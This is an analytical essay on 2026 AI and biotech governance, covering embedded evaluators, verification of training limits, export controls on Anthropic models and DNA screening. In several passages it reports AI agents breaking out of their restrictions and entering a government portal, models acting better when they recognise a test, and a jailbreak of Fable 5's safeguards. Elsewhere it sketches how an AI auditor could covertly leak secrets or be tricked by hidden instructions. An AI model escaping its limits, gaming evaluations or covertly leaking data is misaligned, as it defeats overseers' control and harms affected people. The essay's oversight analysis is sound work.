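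OpenAI let the three investigators work in its offices for six days in total and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and the investigation did not cover the company's earlier incidents or planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

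Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think tighter security alone will not be enough to contain agents as they become more capable. If it were enough, companies would have less reason to slow down.

### Warnings and voluntary pauses

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had slowed its frontier development and helped rally the industry behind an open letter of warning. In September the leaders of frontier companies called for "pacing the frontier". Such statements can show each company that its rivals are worried too, which is useful before a negotiation, but they don't provide for inspectors or penalties.

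The companies' own pauses went further. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

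On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of software tools. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

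These pauses probably cost the companies money, which makes them more convincing than a letter. But each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and what safeguards it needed before restarting. Outsiders could not confirm that training had stopped, and a company that restarted early would not have broken any agreement with its rivals.

### The incentive to keep going

Anthropic pledged in its voluntary safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

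A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three months to build better safeguards can pause and still be three months ahead when it resumes. If its lead is only one month, the same pause leaves it two months behind a rival that may have skipped the safeguards. The careful company then loses customers and staff, and the world's most advanced model is no safer.

This is a reasonable argument for one company, but the rule works badly if every company adopts it. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would pause. In a close race none would, and that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

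Companies could instead promise to pause if their rivals do. This removes the fear of falling behind only if each company can see whether the others have stopped. As with arms control, how well the agreement works depends on how quickly violations are detected. A company that secretly kept training through a three-month pause would gain three months on its rivals if nobody noticed until the end.

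### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have announced no agreement to coordinate their pace, the step that would slow them most directly.

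Evaluators used to mainly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would.

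Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. This followed some bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. It also encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

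OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo describes its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms are narrower than those of METR's assignment at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
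| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert control over them, and whether OpenAI could tell |
| Talking to staff | Much as colleagues would | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |
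| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

Of the other three assignments at OpenAI, METR's is to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

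Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of standards is a fair point, but Anthropic had agreed to much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI chose these narrow terms when it could have offered more.

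The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A rival therefore could not use them to learn whether OpenAI had kept a promise to pause. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI say the company's terms make it easy to hide things. They have a grievance, but they were also closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation and know how such work is done.

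Evaluators who find a serious problem can publish it but cannot stop a training run. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business. METR has no such authority, and Anthropic chose it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight when deciding what to develop.

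It is too early to tell whether they will. If Apollo's team started in mid-November, its four months will end in March 2027. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. None of these limits how quickly a company may develop new models.

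The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that broke it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their new evaluators to it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

That statement did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge of 12 September. When members of a joint agreement can accept only modest terms, the agreement can bring in companies that had promised nothing but also give a company that had promised more an easier standard to meet.

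The strongest pressure on OpenAI has come from outside the accord, in a lawsuit that California filed in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the state wins, a court could order remedies that evaluators cannot.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

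Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

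Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. If the Medicare breach had hit a Chinese portal instead, and OpenAI had taken equally long to report it, Beijing would have learned of it 84 days late even if Washington had passed on the report instantly. The victim might have found the intruder first and taken it for a deliberate attack.

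On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to set up, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

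Neither government has promised to train smaller models or to train them more slowly. If one hid an incident, the other's main remedy would be to stop talking. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Still, an incident channel requires much less trust than a limit on training, because a country can warn of an accident without giving up any capability.

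### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

An agreement to limit training would need something that both sides can measure. The usual proposal is to measure computation, since a large training run needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The total is

computation = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds.

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10^27 operations, and each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. A violator with 100,000 chips would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit.

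The simplest check is to account for every chip from the factory onwards. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so their records would be a good start. But if a country has two million chips and inspectors lose track of 5 per cent, the missing 100,000 are enough for the forbidden run. If they lose track of 1 per cent, the missing 20,000 would need about 19 months to complete it. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plants.

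Better training methods make the task harder. If the computation needed for a given model halves every year, a model that would take the 20,000 missing chips 19 months to train today would take them under five months two years from now. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to count more accurately each time.

Governments could start counting new chips fairly soon, but older, smuggled and domestically made chips would be harder to count. The closest existing measure is an American export rule announced on 16 November. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Because chips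 can be used remotely, an inspector who knows where a chip is may still not know who is using it.

The rule also has a different purpose from arms control. Washington wants to keep chips away from China, while verification would require each country to let the other count its chips. China said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the curbs as a test of improved US-China relations. The curbs could also make Chinese officials less willing to disclose what chips they have.

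Inspections could show how a data centre uses its chips. An inspector might choose some at random and ask the operator for records of their work, then repeat a small part of the calculation to see whether the records are true. If a secret run uses a share *f* of the chips and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 5 per cent, checking 60 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of detection, even if there are two million in total. But inspectors can only check chips they know about, so if the whole secret run is in an undeclared building, they will miss it however many other chips they check. Satellite images could help them find such a building by showing large power supplies and cooling systems, although a cheat could spread the work over several smaller sites.

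Visits could begin as soon as governments allowed them. Reliable records are further off, because they would require chips or software that the operator cannot secretly alter. Training is also hard to tell from ordinary use, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for paying customers.

### Confidential AI auditors

To prove that a data centre has kept to a limit, its operator might have to show inspectors its code, training data and customer records. Companies already resist sharing this kind of information with friendly evaluators. For example, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Companies would be far less willing to share such information with inspectors from a rival government.

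Forethought hopes that an AI auditor could examine the secrets without passing them on. For a limit on training, this might work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether any run in a data centre exceeded 10^27 operations.
2. Experts from both test the auditor and install it on a sealed computer with no outside connection.
3. The operator loads its records onto the computer.
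4. The auditor answers "yes", "no" or "unclear", and both sides see only the answer.
5. Technicians destroy the computer's memory while both sides watch.

The operator has to trust the auditor not to leak anything. Even ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a dishonest auditor could use them to send a small secret in code. To limit such leaks, the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and keep the number small.

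The inspecting side worries instead that the operator might supply false records, tamper with the computer or hide instructions in the data to trick the auditor, much as an agent tricked its opponents in the MIT negotiation competition. Even an honest operator's records could be wrong if the AI systems under audit were able to alter them.

Using two AI auditors, one from each country, would not remove the need for trust. A dishonest operator could rig its auditor to miss violations, or a hostile inspector could rig its own to invent them. If the two disagreed, the governments still would not know whether a violation had occurred. They need one auditor that both trust, but each would have reason to suspect an auditor the other built, because nobody can yet examine a large AI model and rule out hidden behaviour that its developer put there.

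Auditors' mistakes would also cause trouble. If they checked 40 data centres every month and wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of audits, their 480 audits a year would produce about five false accusations, which human inspectors would have to follow up.

Confidential AI auditors are therefore the least ready of these methods, though potentially the most valuable. Like high-stakes negotiation by AI, an audit between rival governments would need security that does not exist yet. It would be safer to use AI auditors first between a company and an evaluator that already works in its offices. For example, an AI auditor could answer METR's questions about a model's architecture. A wrong answer would do less damage in that setting than between two governments.

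### Whether AI helped to bring about the agreements

Forethought thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI, because competition otherwise pushes companies to develop it as fast as possible. There is good evidence that AI helped investigate the Hugging Face attack in 2026, but little that it helped anyone reach an agreement that year.

Wijk and colleagues used software to sort the agents' messages by subject. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. OpenAI gave the investigators unusually generous use of its models, which made a quick investigation much more practical. The software could not reliably tell two of the categories apart, so the researchers merged them.

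The agreements appear to have come from ordinary human bargaining. Bessent worked on the incident channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, and evaluators negotiated with companies over access and redactions. None of the published accounts credits an AI mediator or delegate with finding the terms, though officials and lawyers may well have used AI to draft or summarise documents without saying so.

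Better mediation might not have changed much. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, says he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised more. The obstacle in that case was OpenAI's willingness to keep its promise. A mediator could have found a compromise, but the evaluators should already have had the access Altman pledged.

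AI did contribute unintentionally, because the agents' attack gave companies and governments a shared example of what could go wrong. Most of the promises came after it. Accidents can greatly help coordination, but the next one may be more severe.

### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. Trump has said that winning the AI race is the priority, and Head Topics reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to the Associated Press, he promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. On this view, American restraint would make China more likely to develop powerful AI first, without making powerful AI any less likely.

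This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, for the same reason that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. It is weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check. Supporters cannot yet offer such a limit because the best verification methods are unfinished, but governments have little reason to develop those methods if they rule out every limit in advance. Joint trials of data-centre inspections would let governments develop the methods without committing either country to slow down.

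Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can judge its own model's problems better than an outsider can, and an industry-wide pause would hold back companies whose models are ready. If every developer delayed its models over such concerns, Zuckerberg would have a good case.

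His argument assumes that companies notice problems in time and bear enough of the consequences to act on them. OpenAI took weeks to learn that its agent had entered an Australian government portal, and much of the harm such a breach could cause would fall on patients who have no contract with the company. Meta's delay is evidence that companies can sometimes be cautious despite competition, but it doesn't show how many models other companies should have delayed and did not.

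A pause could also cause the next models to improve in a sudden jump, which would be harder for institutions to handle than steady progress. If companies keep buying chips while they hold back training, and their stock doubles each year, they will end a six-month pause with about 40 per cent more chips than they had at the start. An agreement could reduce the problem by also slowing the growth of data centres, but this would cost chipmakers and builders more and so attract more opposition.

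Others worry about losing the benefits of better AI, including its use in defence. A more capable model might find dangerous software flaws that existing models miss, or write patches that need less human work. But open-source maintainers already cannot keep up with the flaws reported to them, and a pause in training new models would not take away the models that found those flaws.

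## Divided authority over AI and biotechnology

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI model or DNA order needs a body with the legal power to do so. Both fields suffer from fragmentation, meaning that authority over one problem is divided among many bodies with different rules and no common superior. Sceptics of coordination tools argue that better information doesn't help if nobody who receives it has a mandate to act. An agency could learn of a danger within minutes and then spend months working out who is responsible for responding.

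*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to govern, meaning the practical power to inspect and enforce, from the legitimacy of doing so. A regulator with a mandate can order a company to be transparent but be unable to tell whether the company has complied. AI tools could help by reading technical disclosures for an agency with too few engineers. They help much less when an agency understands the danger but has no mandate.

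### What the AI laws require

The main AI laws differ in whom they cover as well as in how strict they are.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations; providers and users of "high-risk" systems | Document models; assess risks and report serious incidents for the largest ones; keep high-risk systems under human oversight | Models: August 2025. High-risk systems: December 2027 and August 2028 |
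| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | Employers | Tell workers about the use of AI in decisions such as hiring; avoid discriminatory effects | January 2026 |
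| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Control content; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion; label AI output | August 2023; current labelling rules September 2025 |

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and planned to start most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in August 2026. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties by 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products such as toys by a year (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Europe had a single law and a clear mandate, so the delay came from slow preparation, which AI might have sped up by helping experts draft the standards.

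Most of the differences between these laws are inconvenient, but developers can still comply with both. A developer that reports a serious incident within New York's three-day deadline will also meet California's, which is later. Gaps between the definitions matter more. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so an agent that broke into a data portal without hurting anyone might not qualify.

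Governments also regulate the same problem in different ways. For AI-generated content, the EU requires a conspicuous notice on realistic fakes, California requires a watermark that free tools can detect, and China requires consent from anyone the content imitates, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A company can obey all three rules at once, but it has to build something different for each.

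Some conflicts are harder to escape. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. Weyl and colleagues note that a cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" lets people prove their age from a government ID without revealing anything else. This method could resolve the conflict if legislators accepted such a proof as verification.

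### Washington and the states

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the states have written their own. By the count of CCIA, a tech trade group, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The group estimates that a federal law overriding the state laws would save the government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

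Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress or bypassed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which its own rules would override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

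Pressure from Washington has worked better than formal orders. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, belongs to the president's party. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Washington did not supply a federal rule in its place.

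Two proposals in Congress would change this. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act in the House would initially have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which the federal minimum would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

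A floor gives companies less certainty than a single national rule, and someone must decide which state laws count as more protective. But a ceiling is risky when the technology changes quickly. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

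On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The shutdown took only hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The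 law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

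It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because a user abroad gets answers but never receives the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

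The department's best reply is that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It also calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

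On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

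The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including competitors', found the same flaws when it tested them. Anthropic had much to gain from that result, but the government did not publish evidence against it.

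Better information might have helped. Before sending the letter, the department could have used software to run the reported requests on a dozen models in an afternoon and learned whether Fable 5 added anything to what attackers already had. But no rule required it to make that comparison first, and there was no agreed measure of how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale that considers what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack become possible, how much work an attack takes and how easily others could discover the technique.

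The department acted three days after the models' release, far faster than a legislature could have, but it had to use a power designed for another purpose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, while the danger depended on what people asked the model to do. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept his access while a security team at a European hospital would have lost it. The order presumably also covered the British government's testers, who had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks.

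A narrower remedy would have been to restrict Fable 5's cybersecurity functions while the two sides examined the report. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licences.

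Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law. The administration has also made informal requests, including one that led OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Synthetic DNA and the weakest link

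The Fable 5 order could work because one company controlled both models. In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant sets everyone's level of safety. If each of *n* independent providers has probability *p* of complying with a rule, the probability that all comply is *p*^*n*.

| Providers | Chance that each complies | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
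| 100 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

If each of 100 providers independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one does not. Making each provider ten times less likely to fail reduces that risk about as much as having a tenth as many providers.

Synthetic DNA is a good example. Laboratories order it from commercial suppliers for work on vaccines, crops and much else. Many large suppliers voluntarily screen orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. They compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. A supplier that screens orders pays for the work, but the public gains little if a dangerous customer can buy from one that doesn't.

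Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. At the end of 2025, none of the United States, Britain and the European Union had a law in force requiring every supplier to screen. An American framework from 2024 would have made federally funded laboratories buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a binding duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states have to approve such proposals before they become law.

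Even a strict law would leave a gap if it covered only some countries. Suppose 60 of the 100 suppliers are in countries where enforcement is perfect, and each of the other 40 screens with probability 0.99. The chance that all 100 screen is then 0.99^40, or 67 per cent. If each of the other 40 screens with probability 0.9, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Stricter rules for the 60 suppliers that already comply would not raise that figure, so it would be better to focus on the other 40.

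These figures are not probabilities of an attack, because a dangerous customer would also have to find the careless supplier and have the skill to use what it sold. Suppliers' decisions also aren't independent. If all suppliers use the same software, they are more likely to comply together, but one fault could affect them all.

Software can still make compliance cheaper. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, offers free screening tools, so a small supplier no longer has to build its own. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had privately warned the makers of screening software about a weakness and helped them fix it before publication, which required no government's permission. But the fix helps only where suppliers screen orders, and making the tools free doesn't require suppliers to use them.

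Frontier AI is less exposed to this problem because it has few developers. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had a 99 per cent chance of complying, there would be a 94 per cent chance that all of them complied. These companies also want customers in California and Europe, so the rules of the strictest large market can influence how they behave elsewhere. Those rules have less influence on a developer that gives its model away and has no business in those places.

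### The defence of many centres

By the same arithmetic, divided authority can be an advantage when only one participant needs to succeed. Suppose ten legislatures each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a good rule for AI incidents. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single legislature. This assumes that the legislatures do not all make the same mistake, and the others must still recognise the good rule and copy it.

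The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying such arrangements, known as polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making bodies adjust to one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities, where reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. They found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments usually did better at direct services such as patrols, while crime laboratories worked well when several departments shared a large one.

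In *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010), Ostrom argued that cities and regions should not wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions. They could learn from each other's attempts, and some measures would pay for themselves locally. She accepted that divided efforts could be inconsistent and that some participants would free-ride. She also accepted that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, which is another case of the weakest-link problem.

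In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor made a related argument for regime complexes, which are loosely linked sets of agreements and institutions with no overall hierarchy. They thought a regime complex could be more flexible than one comprehensive treaty because governments can choose different arrangements for different problems and change one without reopening the rest. The talks on biological weapons and pandemics show the drawback of seeking a single treaty, since nothing is settled until members accept the whole text.

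Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp opened the debate about AI with *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought a central international body could have more political weight and spare governments from attending many overlapping forums. It would also make it harder for states and companies to choose whichever forum suited them best. But such a body could take years to create and might be hard to reform if badly designed. If its mandate was broad, it might have to ask little of its members to attract many of them. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering related problems could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

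There is some evidence that American states learn from one another's AI laws. New York amended its law to follow California's more closely, though it kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act both adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices. Industry could call this correcting an error, but EPIC thinks it removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado acted under pressure from lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, before anyone could see the 2024 law's results, so other states can learn little about whether that law would have worked.

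Dividing authority among several bodies can also limit the damage when one fails. Suppliers in the industry consortium kept screening DNA orders after the American framework stalled. If a single world authority stalled, it would have no substitute, and giving one body so much power would also be dangerous.

Ostrom's police study suggests a way to combine the two approaches. States could keep their own rules but share test laboratories, definitions of an incident and a minimum standard, much as police departments shared crime laboratories. Floor preemption is similar, since a federal minimum would raise the weakest state's standard and let the others go further. DNA suppliers sell across borders, so their minimum standard would have to be international.

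### What AI tools have done for regulators

Software has already helped officials search through rules that have piled up over decades. Researchers at Stanford University built a system that uses language models to search legal codes, and San Francisco's city attorney used it to find hundreds of reports that the law required city departments to write. After his staff checked the results, he proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. The search would have taken people a very long time without the software, but the city's elected supervisors still had to vote on the changes.

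The same method could compare incident rules in California, New York and Europe, and draft one report that satisfied all three. This would remove much of the cost companies complain about without forcing any legislature to give up its law. The method would be less reliable for vague rules, because courts and regulators decide what they mean.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that uses AI to find and sort news reports of AI incidents. Like HealthMap in the first days of COVID-19, it can find only what somebody has published, so it could not have detected the June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal before the news came out. Confidential reports from developers would cover unpublished incidents, but a regulator needs legal power to demand them and often a separate agreement to share them with other countries.

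Regulators have also begun to use AI for their own reviews. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and one official said it did in minutes some work that used to take three days. The next month CNN reported that employees had found made-up studies in its answers. Checking those answers uses up some of the time saved, but an agency that skipped the checks could make bad decisions faster.

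A simpler obstacle in Congress is that some committee leaders want to protect their jurisdictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea. Committee leaders already know that their responsibilities overlap, so an AI system that could summarise every AI bill before every committee in a morning would not remove this obstacle.

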